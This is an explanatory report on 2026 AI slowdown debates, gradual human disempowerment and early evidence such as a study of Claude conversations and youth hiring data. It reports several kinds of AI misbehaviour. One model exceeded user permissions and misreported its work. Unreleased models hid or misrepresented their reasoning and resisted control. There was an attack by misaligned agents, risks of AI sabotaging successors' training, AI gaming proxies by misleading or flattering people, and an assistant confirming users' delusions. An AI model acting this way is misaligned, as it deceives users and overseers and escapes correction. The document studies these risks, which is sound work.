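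These pauses are the best evidence against the idea that competition leaves companies no choice but to cut safety work short. OpenAI and Anthropic were both reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of about a trillion dollars, and each risked losing customers to the other. OpenAI also introduced monitoring that alerts its security staff within 30 minutes and automatically pauses the activity if they can't resolve the problem in that time. Anthropic cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters, and had moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April.

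But the pauses were short and covered only part of each company's work. At the rate of safety research in Gan's model, a two-week pause would cut a 75% risk of catastrophe only to about 73.5%. The pauses also followed public failures, and both companies paused in the same summer, so neither showed that it would pause for long while its main rival kept working. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, called the pauses a good first step. He told Nolan that the industry needed predictable slowdowns that outsiders could verify, and that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing.

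OpenAI also delayed the release of its Astra model to strengthen the safeguards, as Gibson (2026) reported on 14 September in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*. Gibson places the delay in the previous week, but it must have come earlier, since Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) report in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

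At the end of September, OpenAI stopped the rollout of another new model over safety concerns. The model had problems staying within the task and permissions a user had given and reporting accurately on what it had done. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, a complexity scientist in London, compared releasing such a model to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but said that such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process.

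The halted rollout is weaker evidence of restraint than the training pauses. An assistant that exceeds its permissions and misreports its work would first harm the company's own customers, and Trout expects market forces to discourage such accidents. Holding back a model that mainly endangered people other than its customers would be better evidence that a company is willing to lose money for safety.

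Government action caused some of that year's delays. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and American officials pushed OpenAI into a staged release of GPT-5.6. These cases show that a government can slow a release, but they are weak evidence of what a company would do under competition alone.

### Who asked for a slowdown, and why?

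Many people who build frontier models say that competition keeps them from slowing down. On 28 July 2026, AI company employees published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to back international work on the technical and political means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Automated AI development means AI doing the research needed to build better AI. The employees did not ask any company to slow down at that point. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher who had talked to many of the signatories, said they wanted the option of slowing down later and did not want a pause.

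Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development* reported 1,273 verified signatories to the statement. They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Employees of Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the French company Mistral also signed. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies within hours, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language. In June, according to Semafor, Anthropic had already said the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development.

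The signatories said "intense competitive pressure" kept any company from slowing down alone. They know more than outsiders about how their companies make decisions, so their account is useful evidence. But it also lets a company blame others for its own speed. The request was also easy to sign, because it was addressed to a government and required no employer to give anything up.

The warnings became more direct in September. Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Two days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, left Anthropic and accused them of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported Coxon's warning. Hubinger believed the company was trying its best but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

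On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was speeding up its own development, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of misaligned AI agents might do if they were more capable. Amodei said that an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. The essay sets out three steps:

1. **Outside evaluators.** Each frontier company gives an independent team ongoing access, much like an employee's, to check whether it keeps its safety promises.
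2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes cooperation between rivals difficult.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which does not limit its speed. Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress.

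Elon Musk, the head of rival company xAI, wrote "Dario is right", and OpenAI's Sam Altman also publicly agreed with the call for a slowdown, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was considering slowing development. The US government did not join them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said days earlier that America could not pause because China would not, and President Trump wrote "Whoever wins AI, WINS!"

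Critics questioned Amodei's motives for writing the essay. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf doubts that the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. David Sacks, a former White House AI official, called the proposal regulatory capture, meaning that an industry shapes the rules in its own favour. Global Times' *US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026) develops the same charge, quoting Liu Dian, a researcher at Fudan University, who said that large companies could afford audits and safety tests while smaller and later competitors would struggle. Global Times also has an interest in the dispute, because it is Chinese state media and Amodei supported export controls on chips for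 China in his essay.

The objection about smaller competitors is serious, because a company in the lead gains from a rule that freezes everyone's position, whether or not its fears are sincere. That doesn't make the danger less real, but it is a reason to let someone other than the leading companies write the rules. The planned share sales are harder to interpret. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) describes them as pressure to keep releasing better models, since investors expect growth. A Chinese analyst in Global Times suggests that Anthropic could use talk of a slowdown to present weaker revenue growth as responsible leadership. Because the same share sale can explain both racing and calling for restraint, it is poor evidence of what the executives believe.

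Costly actions are more informative. Global Times lists Anthropic's new contracts for computing power, including $35 billion with Lambda, $45 billion with Nscale and more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years. A company that expected to stop developing new models would be unlikely to sign them, although it could use the computers to serve existing models to more customers. The newspaper also repeats a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic had not paused or slowed its own work, but this omits the training pause that Anthropic had disclosed two weeks earlier.

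At the end of November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. By then, outside evaluators had begun working inside the company. Amodei also proposed legislation that included speed limits to stop AI from taking over the whole job of building its successors. Unlike a voluntary promise, such a law would bind Anthropic's rivals as well.

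### What changes if the strongest models stay inside the companies?

By November 2026, some employees doubted that their companies could safely release their strongest models. For *AI employees sound alarm*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates at OpenAI and Anthropic. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that the unreleased models were difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some models hid or misrepresented their reasoning. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. Some feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

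The sources were anonymous, and people who talk to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues. Neither company rejected their concerns in its reply. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost. It also said it had delayed pre-training of a recent model, the first stage of building it, to allow more time for security.

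Keeping the strongest models inside the company would make some dangers less likely but not others. Gradual drift and sudden breakdown both require AI to spread through society. A hospital can't come to depend on a model it has no access to, so both harms would come mainly from weaker models that companies had already released. The strongest models could still affect society indirectly. One idea in Mills's report is for companies to offer business and scientific products built on these models without releasing the models themselves.

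A company can use a model to build a better one without releasing it, so a fast takeoff doesn't need customers. Withholding the model could even speed up the work, if the company ran research on the computers that would have served customers. The company would still face pressure to skip safety tests, and its rivals would find it harder to see how far ahead it was, which weakens mutual restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

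Anthropic recognises this danger in its policy. It expects the risk of serious sabotage by AI to arise first inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence people use to judge their safety. Its risk reports must therefore cover any internal model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Within 30 days of finding that a new internal model falls into this category, it must publicly explain how the model affects the risks.

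The Hugging Face attack shows why safety checks at release are not enough. One of the models involved was a research prototype that OpenAI said it had never intended to release, so a rule that applied only to public launches would not have covered it. OpenAI did not switch the prototype off, encrypt it or bar its researchers from using it until after the attack.

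## How could deployed AI push society off course gradually?

Gradual drift could come from ordinary AI products that institutions adopt one decision at a time, each time for a good reason. It doesn't require an escaped or secret model.

Suppose a tax authority employs 1,000 officers who decide which returns to audit, whom to fine and who may pay late. Each year it hands AI 15% of the decisions that people still make, and it cuts its staff in proportion. People make 85% of the decisions after one year, 72% after two and about 20% after ten.

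Every handover passes its annual review. The AI costs less and answers within minutes, and taxpayers appeal fewer of its decisions. The handovers also shrink, from 15 percentage points in the first year to 3.5 in the tenth, so the change seems to be slowing just when few remaining officers know how to do the work.

Suppose the authority wants its officers to make every decision again. If training an officer takes two years, and each experienced officer can train one recruit at a time, the number of officers can at most double every two years.

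| Years of handovers | Decisions people still make | Handed over in the last year | Time to train a full staff again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 15 points | 2 years |
| 5 | 44% | 8 points | 4 years |
| 10 | 20% | 3.5 points | 6 years |
| 20 | 4% | 0.7 points | 10 years |

None of this has to be harmful. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to restore it. A parliament that understands the rules its AI applies, and could rebuild the staff in six years, is still in charge. The number of decisions an AI makes is also a crude measure of its influence, because an AI that settles a million routine cases may have less influence than one that chooses which rules to apply.

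Christiano, Kulveit and colleagues, and Kasirzadeh each explain how such handovers could turn out badly. In Christiano's account, AI pursues the wrong target. Kulveit and colleagues worry that institutions will stop needing people. Kasirzadeh worries that many small harms will leave society unable to recover from the next one.

### Why is it hard to take the decisions back?

The table is optimistic because it assumes that the remaining officers stay good at their jobs. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that long use of AI wears down the mental skills needed to supervise it. Recruits would also struggle to learn the job, since junior officers learn on routine cases and AI takes those first. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that this could cut off the supply of future experts and leave people who can delegate a task but can't judge the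 result.

Delegating work to AI can also lead people to delegate more. In the mathematical model of *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026), people who always delegate the same share of their work end up at the same level of skill, wherever they started. If they adjust how much they delegate as they go, two lasting outcomes are possible, because less practice lowers a person's skill, which makes delegating more attractive and reduces practice further. People who start with enough skill and little enough reliance on AI keep learning, while the others delegate permanently and lose their skill. The model is deliberately simple and doesn't predict how many people would end up in each group.

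*The enrichment paradox* (2026) goes further and concludes that removing the AI can't restore a skill that has disappeared completely, because people have nothing left to build on. But the paper's equation includes a small allowance for relearning from scratch through education, so recovery would be slow but possible. With the AI switched off, the equation implies that going from no skill to half of full skill would take about three and a half times as long as going from a fifth to half.

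Bringing the officers back would also be expensive. The authority has spent its savings elsewhere, and a minister would have to pay for the officers' training while the AI was already doing the work. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that institutions acting rationally won't make that investment. Lawmakers may also have written more complicated tax rules because AI could apply them, and a human office might be unable to cope with them.

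In *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy* (2026), the AI researcher Richard Ngo offers a reason why annual reviews would miss the problem. Efficiency gains appear quickly and are easy to measure. Autonomy, which Ngo roughly defines as the ability to survive and pursue your plans even when others act against you, is much harder to measure. Autonomy matters most when things go badly. A tax authority that can't work without its supplier's AI collects taxes just as well as one that can, until the supplier triples its price or a hostile state disables the system. Ngo compares this to free trade, which brought economic gains but left even most American military supply chains dependent on production in China.

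This is a reason to keep some trained officers in reserve, but not to refuse AI, since every tax office already depends on electricity and software that it couldn't replace. The reserve officers' salaries would appear in every budget, even though their value would be clear only in an emergency.

### What if AI pursues only what people can measure?

*What failure looks like* contrasts persuading Bob to vote for Alice with helping Bob work out whether he should. A campaign can learn to persuade him by trying many messages and seeing which ones work. It can't learn to help him decide in the same way, because it may not be clear for decades whether Alice would bring about the kind of society Bob wants.

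Institutions already favour goals they can measure. Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap between these goals and others because it can try far more strategies than people can. Suppose one in 10,000 possible letters to taxpayers would sharply reduce appeals by making them look hopeless. An official who tries 20 letters has a 0.2% chance of finding such a letter. A system that tries 50,000 has a 99% chance, and it will then use that letter because it scores best, even though nobody asked it to mislead anyone.

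The number of appeals was a reasonable proxy for fair decisions as long as officers wrote the letters. It stops being one when AI gets good at reducing appeals whether or not the decisions are fair. Christiano expects the same to happen across society. Companies would profit by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Police forces would create a sense of security by hiding their failures. Investors who want to improve the world would pay advisers who are good at convincing them they have.

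People would notice some of this and try to repair it, but each repair could add another proxy. The tax authority might ask taxpayers whether they feel fairly treated, and the AI would then write letters that make them feel that way even when the fine is wrong. Next, the authority might have officers check a sample of decisions by hand. That would work until the cases became too complicated for a person to check, and the authority would then train a second AI to audit the first. It would have to reward the auditor for something, such as finding errors that officials accept as errors, so the auditor would become good at finding mistakes that officials can recognise, and the others would remain.

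People may never all agree that things have gone wrong, because they really would get richer for a while and the changes would look much like familiar corporate lobbying. Christiano expects popular movements for reform, but thinks most would be poorly directed. Some countries might restrict AI severely, but he expects them to fall behind economically and militarily.

This version requires misaligned AI, but AI might be able to help fix the misalignment. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson doubts that AI could stay slightly misaligned for long, because developers could put millions of very capable AI systems to work on alignment. If those systems were reasonably well aligned, they would make progress and their successors would be better aligned. If they secretly sabotaged the work, the danger would be power-seeking AI, which is an older concern.

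Davidson admits that AI might do whatever earns its reward, neither sabotaging the research nor caring whether it succeeds, but he expects people to notice that. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* answered differently in the comments, arguing that researchers might know how to align AI, but competition will keep companies from using aligned systems if they perform much worse than the alternatives.

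### What happens when institutions no longer need people?

Even if a tax authority's AI applies the law exactly as parliament intended, people could still lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways people keep institutions serving their interests. People can apply pressure deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting a company, but they also have influence because institutions can't function without their work, taxes and cooperation. This dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

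Wages make up about 60% of American output, and consumers do about 70% of the spending, so companies mostly make what people want. AI could reduce both shares. A company can copy a trained AI system for the price of the computing power, run it day and night, and avoid the taxes and labour rules that come with employees. Students who expect AI to take over a profession stop training for it, so employers have fewer people to hire and more reason to automate.

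In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues illustrate, wages grow at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so rising wages would not prove that workers are safe. People may also lose influence while they still have jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that workers will first compete with teams of people and AI. If those teams win because they are more productive, but their work reflects human values less well, important work will drift away from those values while people still do part of it.

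Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a harsher outcome. In the milder one, people live well on investments or state payments, but more and more of the economy serves purposes unrelated to them. In the harsher one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and necessities become unaffordable even though the economy looks rich.

**Culture.** Until now, ideas have needed people to spread them. A belief that ruined its followers tended to disappear along with their communities, which limited the damage it could do. AI systems can also write, recommend and pass on ideas, so a harmful idea might survive even if it ruined the people who held it.

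Microsoft's Bing chatbot is a small early example. In 2023 it displayed a volatile, defensive personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations online, and the posts ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in models from other companies. Kulveit and colleagues say that Sydney did little actual harm, but they mention it as a pattern that spread partly because machines could easily reproduce it.

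Governments have needed citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue, depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. Suppose a protest movement persuades a tenth of workers to stop paying tax. A government that raises 60% of its revenue from workers loses 6% of its revenue. If it raises only 5% from workers and the rest from AI companies, it loses 0.5%.

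Soldiers and police officers can also refuse an order, and a government that mistreats them risks a coup. Automated forces would remove much of that risk. With AI surveillance, a government might stop a protest before it grew large enough to matter.

The state could try to protect people from the economy by taxing AI and paying everyone an income, but citizens would then depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this a shifted burden, because the remedy relies more on the state just as the state has less reason to listen to citizens. Regulating AI-made culture has a similar drawback, since it gives officials more power over what citizens see and believe. Meanwhile, companies that profit from automation can spend some of the profit on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades, and so win laws and attitudes that favour more automation.

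These links can also work in people's favour. Davidson asks why institutions that serve people today wouldn't help keep one another that way. For example, voters could demand a share of AI profits while they still have jobs and savings. Kulveit and colleagues show that influence can flow in both directions, but they don't measure which direction is stronger. Their paper, which appeared at a machine-learning conference as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, makes an argument and presents no new data.

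### Could people lose influence if every AI did what its owner asked?

Kulveit and colleagues think so, but Davidson mostly disagrees. Their exchange concerns owners, voters and leaders.

Owners could use AI to invest their money as well as any AI could invest its own. If the law allowed AI systems to earn wages, competition would push those wages down towards the cost of the computers they run on, leaving the systems little to save. Governments could also tax those wages. Davidson therefore expects wealth to concentrate among people rather than pass to AI systems.

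Jan Kulveit replied in the comments that property is only as secure as the state that enforces it. A worker who loses her savings today can still earn a wage, but she couldn't once AI did all the work. Kulveit also said that people may not control income that someone else collects in their name. For example, Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from offices that began collecting customs around the 13th century. The king once had a large say in what they collected and how the money was spent, but now he has almost none.

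This example may be better evidence for Davidson's side. Another commenter pointed out that kings noticed they were losing power. Charles I tried to rule against Parliament and was executed, James II lost his throne, and later monarchs, aware of what had happened to them, gave way peacefully. On that reading, the closest parallel is a violent takeover by AI in some countries, followed by surrender in others.

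Davidson thinks voters could respond to the problems as they appear, because gradual harm leaves people time to study it with AI's help. He also asks how the presidents of the United States and China, or the heads of the leading AI companies, could lose power if truthful AI advisers warned them years in advance. These leaders are few enough to negotiate, and they deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma easier to sustain.

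But good advice won't help leaders who don't want it, and leaders often choose bad advisers today. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* expects some leaders to knowingly accept a bargain in which they stay rich and powerful for a hundred years and AI takes over afterwards. Others would have to accept similar bargains to keep up. Rivals who want to cooperate must also agree on how to divide the gains, and there may be no division that all of them consider fair.

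Kulveit also asks whom a government's AI would be aligned to. If it serves the state as an institution, ministers might end up approving recommendations they have no real power to change. If it serves the president personally, a republic becomes a dictatorship, and Kulveit expects citizens and officials to resist. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that the more faithfully a very powerful AI pursues its controllers' goals, the more power those people have over everyone else.

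Davidson tried to construct the strongest argument that humans could be disempowered even if alignment were solved. In this scenario, customers prefer AI that flatters them, so companies stop selling truthful AI. People who warn about the future seem to be attacking everyone else's way of life, and those who still want the truth control less than 1% of the world's wealth. Davidson found this story more convincing than expected but still considered the risk small, because companies have to make AI truthful wherever customers can check its answers, and that truthfulness might carry over to questions nobody can check.

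The argument that most people could lose influence without misaligned AI is much stronger than the argument that everyone could. A government that depends less on taxpayers might neglect its citizens, but this doesn't explain why its leaders would neglect their own interests.

### How could small harms add up to a large one?

Kasirzadeh's account depends on resilience, a society's ability to recover from a shock, because each disruption makes the next one harder to absorb.

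Suppose a country suffers one serious disruption a year and needs six months to recover from the first. If each recovery takes 10% longer than the one before, the ninth takes almost 13 months. From then on, every disruption arrives before the country has recovered from the last. Because the disruptions didn't grow, anyone tracking only their size would have seen no warning.

Kasirzadeh's "perfect storm MISTER" scenario shows how several kinds of harm might combine. The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In the scenario, by 2040, fabricated videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals hijack refrigerators and other household devices to attack power grids and communication networks. Private laboratories with little expertise use AI to develop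 deadlier pathogens. People who assume someone is always watching stop saying what they think.

Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Plans for a basic income have fallen short because companies resisted the taxes to pay for it. World trade has split into American-led and Chinese-centred blocs with competing digital currencies.

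The attack on the power grids comes when the world can no longer cope with it. Blackouts bring down financial markets that AI-driven manipulation has already weakened. Riots follow, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Most of this doesn't require misaligned AI. In the scenario, AI systems largely do what criminals, propagandists and governments ask of them, though AI errors make the final crisis worse.

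Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects, and answers that today's world is far more interconnected. Kasirzadeh's example is COVID-19, which began as an outbreak in one region and soon disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows how quickly trouble can spread, but it is poor evidence that the damage would be permanent, since most economies recovered within a few years. Kasirzadeh also leaves open which warning signs would show that a society was close to the threshold, so for now it would be hard to tell an accumulating catastrophe from a run of bad years.

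### Would people fight back?

The most direct criticism of gradual accounts is that they show people resisting too little. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds that Kasirzadeh's paper and *Gradual Disempowerment* describe only feedback that makes matters worse. In Jedlička's view, both papers borrow the idea of interacting systems from the social sciences but neglect conflict and people's capacity to organise.

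People have often resisted new technology. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička concedes that these revolts often had little lasting direct effect. But many of the people whose jobs AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to demand rules on AI.

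Countries would also react differently. The European Union has stronger worker protections than the United States and might absorb job losses more easily. China's Communist Party could restrict deployment directly and control how the public talks about it. Jedlička therefore doubts that disempowerment would be as uniform as the phrase "global and permanent" in *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests.

People could even react to a technology they fear before it exists. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Fear of superintelligence might have the opposite effect, leading people to stop anyone from building it. Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean the point at which reactions to an expected breakthrough become strong enough to redirect AI's development.

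Resistance would achieve more if it came early. In the tax example, if the public revolted after five years of handovers, the authority would need four years to train a full staff again. After fifteen years, it would need eight.

People in these accounts are somewhat less passive than Jedlička suggests. Christiano expects reform movements, and some countries trying to stop. Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulating risk includes partial recoveries, and the paper describes citizens resisting surveillance, although governments respond with more surveillance. Kulveit and colleagues discuss revolution but expect AI to help governments prevent it. These writers include resistance but think it would probably fail. Jedlička accepts that drift could continue for a long time before unrest interrupted it, and that a failed uprising could entrench the existing order for decades.

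Even a successful movement would have to defend what it had won. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measures such as mandatory human oversight of critical decisions and higher taxes on AI revenue, but expect these to be stopgaps. The more such a rule costs, the more companies and governments gain by evading it, and a country that keeps the rule may fall behind one that doesn't. A law requiring tax officers to decide half of all cases would preserve their skills, but the government would see in every budget how much it could save by repealing the law.

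## What evidence is there that people are already losing influence to AI?

Some people let AI make personal decisions that they later regret, and companies in the United States and France are hiring fewer young people for work that AI can do. A gradual loss of influence to AI would produce both patterns, but so could ordinary technological change. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to measure whether people are losing the ability to decide, to bargain and to reverse decisions, which they have barely begun to do.

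### What would count as losing influence?

People can use AI heavily without losing influence to it. Tax officers who ask AI to draft every letter keep their influence as long as they can reject the drafts and could manage without them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly argues that delegation is not disempowerment while people keep real decision rights, can replace the system and have institutions able to change the arrangement.

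At the tax authority, a loss of influence might look like this:

| Ability | Sign of loss | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| To decide | Officers approve the AI's decisions even when they are wrong | Officers' own decisions on a sample of cases, made before they see the AI's |
| To bargain | A strike no longer delays tax collection | Pay, staffing and the effects of strikes over many years |
| To reverse | The office can't work with the AI switched off | Regular drills without the AI |

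Simpler statistics, such as how often officers overrule the AI, can mislead. Suppose the AI gets 10% of cases wrong and officers catch half of the errors, so they overrule it in 5% of cases. If that rate later falls to 1%, the AI may now get only 2% of cases wrong while officers still catch half the errors, or it may still get 10% wrong while officers catch only one error in ten.

Some losses of influence are harder to measure. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes three forms of disempowerment drawn from the philosopher Adam Bales. In domination, AI systems actively exercise power over people. In incapacitation, they undermine people's power to get what they want. In disenfranchisement, AI plays the key role in determining humanity's future. Surveys and payroll records would not show this last form directly.

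A slow change would also be hard to detect with a single measurement. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that armed forces might not notice small losses of control until they had given up their authority. It suggests following the same systems over time.

Without such data, Sahoo has to rely on older research into outsourcing and organisational learning, from which he or she assumes that institutions lose 8% of their capacity a year. The paper also tests rates from 3% to 15%. An institution would lose half its capacity in about 23 years at 3% a year, but in just over four years at 15%.

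Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, proposes a mathematical index for an AI that can only give advice. In the model, a person follows the advice in a fraction ε of decisions and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Reliance changes from one round to the next:

next ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here η is how strongly the AI's messages build reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. If η is 0.10 and δ is 0.05, someone who starts out ignoring the advice follows it in 10% of decisions after one round and 54% after ten, eventually leveling off at about two-thirds.

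Oberman defines a person's power as what they can guarantee no matter what the AI advises. The disempowerment index is instead the value the person could have achieved without the AI, minus the value they can expect given how they now behave, both judged by their original goals.

For example, a driver who arrives on time for 8 trips out of 10 when she navigates alone starts following an app on half her trips. If the app always misdirected her, she would arrive on time for only 4 trips, so the result she can guarantee has fallen from 8 to 4. If the app always gets her there on time, she can expect to be on time for 9. The index is then 8 − 9 = −1, which counts as a gain even though she has become more dependent on the app.

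To calculate the index for real people, researchers would need to know what those people wanted at the start, how well they would have done alone and how often they follow the advice. A company could estimate how well people do alone by withholding advice from some users at random. But the index always uses people's original ability as the baseline, even though skills fade without practice. It also doesn't account for changes in what people want.

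### What do conversations with an AI assistant show?

*Who's in Charge?* is the first large study of signs of disempowerment in real AI conversations. Mrinank Sharma, Miles McCain, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud analysed 1.5 million conversations between consumers and Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and Douglas and Duvenaud had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*.

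Researchers have studied what they call situational disempowerment. A person is disempowered in this sense if their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. For example, someone deciding whether to support a building project in a forest could be wrong about which species live there, be pressured into ranking jobs above wildlife, or send the council an AI-written comment that misstates their view.

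Losing a skill doesn't by itself mean losing influence. A sailor who can no longer navigate by the stars can still use GPS to go where she wants.

The researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment, because a transcript rarely shows what someone truly values. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". The researchers also looked for signs that disempowerment had actually happened, such as a user regretting a message the AI had written.

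| Type of potential harm | What a severe case looks like | Severe cases | Signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion about a government plot | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Distorted value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to the AI | 0.01% to 0.076% | None found |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 0.01% to 0.076% | 0.018% |

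These rates are low, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases of potentially distorted beliefs daily. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for some kind of harm, compared with less than 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of use.

In the worst cases, the AI told users they were right to believe that intelligence agencies were stalking them. Other users asked it what to write to a partner, sent its words unchanged and came back for the next message. Some regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

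The true rates could be higher or lower. People who regret taking advice may never return to say so, and the first filter missed about a tenth of the moderate and severe cases. The ratings are also imprecise. The stronger model came within one level of the human rating more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so the model could still rate a case "severe" that a human rated "moderate".

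In a different set of more than 500,000 conversations, which users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025, moderate and severe potential became more common, rising sharply around June 2025. This was partly because users discussed personal subjects more often, but the rate also rose within those subjects.

That doesn't prove AI was gaining influence over its users. They may have become more willing to mention their troubles. Fewer people may also have left ratings to complain about Claude's mistakes as it got better at technical work, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the sample. Signs of actual harm rose in summer 2025 too, but fell at the end of the period.

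Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm, and to those in which they had apparently come to believe something false. Their ratings were well below average when they had acted against their values or adopted judgements that weren't their own, perhaps because they noticed those harms more easily.

Christiano's account predicts this problem, because approval is only a proxy for whether advice helps. The researchers also tested a preference model, which scores answers during training by how likely people are to prefer them. They gave Claude 360 prompts designed to bring out harmful answers and had the preference model choose among up to 32 answers to each. But this had little effect on how common harmful answers were, so the training signal did little to prevent the problem and didn't drive the AI towards it.

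An AI's incentive to build reliance may not show up in short conversations. In one of Oberman's examples, an AI that seeks approval in each round gains by making the user more dependent if the session lasts 16 rounds, but not if it lasts 15. *Who's in Charge?* examined each conversation separately, so it couldn't follow one person's reliance over months.

The study also did not compare AI with other sources of advice. Friends, horoscopes and internet forums confirmed people's false beliefs long before chatbots existed, so we would expect some of these cases from ordinary technological change too. Under gradual drift, we would more specifically expect the same people to overrule the AI less each year and find it harder to manage without it.

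### Are employers hiring fewer people?

The most detailed employment data come from ADP, an American payroll company. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. These firms employed 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month. The economists ranked occupations by exposure, meaning how much of their work a language model could do, and divided them into five groups.

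Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other jobs. A year earlier, this gap was 15%. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

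Companies mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. The declines in young people's employment were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Where people mainly use it to help with their own work, employment was flat or rising. Total employment at these firms grew by about 6%, and by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

AI may not have caused the whole gap. The gap shrinks when the economists account for education, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Jobs more and less exposed to AI were also already diverging in some ways before ChatGPT. But the gap remains when the economists exclude technology firms and computer occupations, and it kept growing long after interest rates had peaked. In a summary of the paper, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the economists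 add that estimates adjusted for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the choice of method. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on young workers in the United States and Britain.

French data show a similar pattern in hiring. *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, Banque de France, October 2026) found that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. According to Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026), junior hiring in office jobs fell by 28%.

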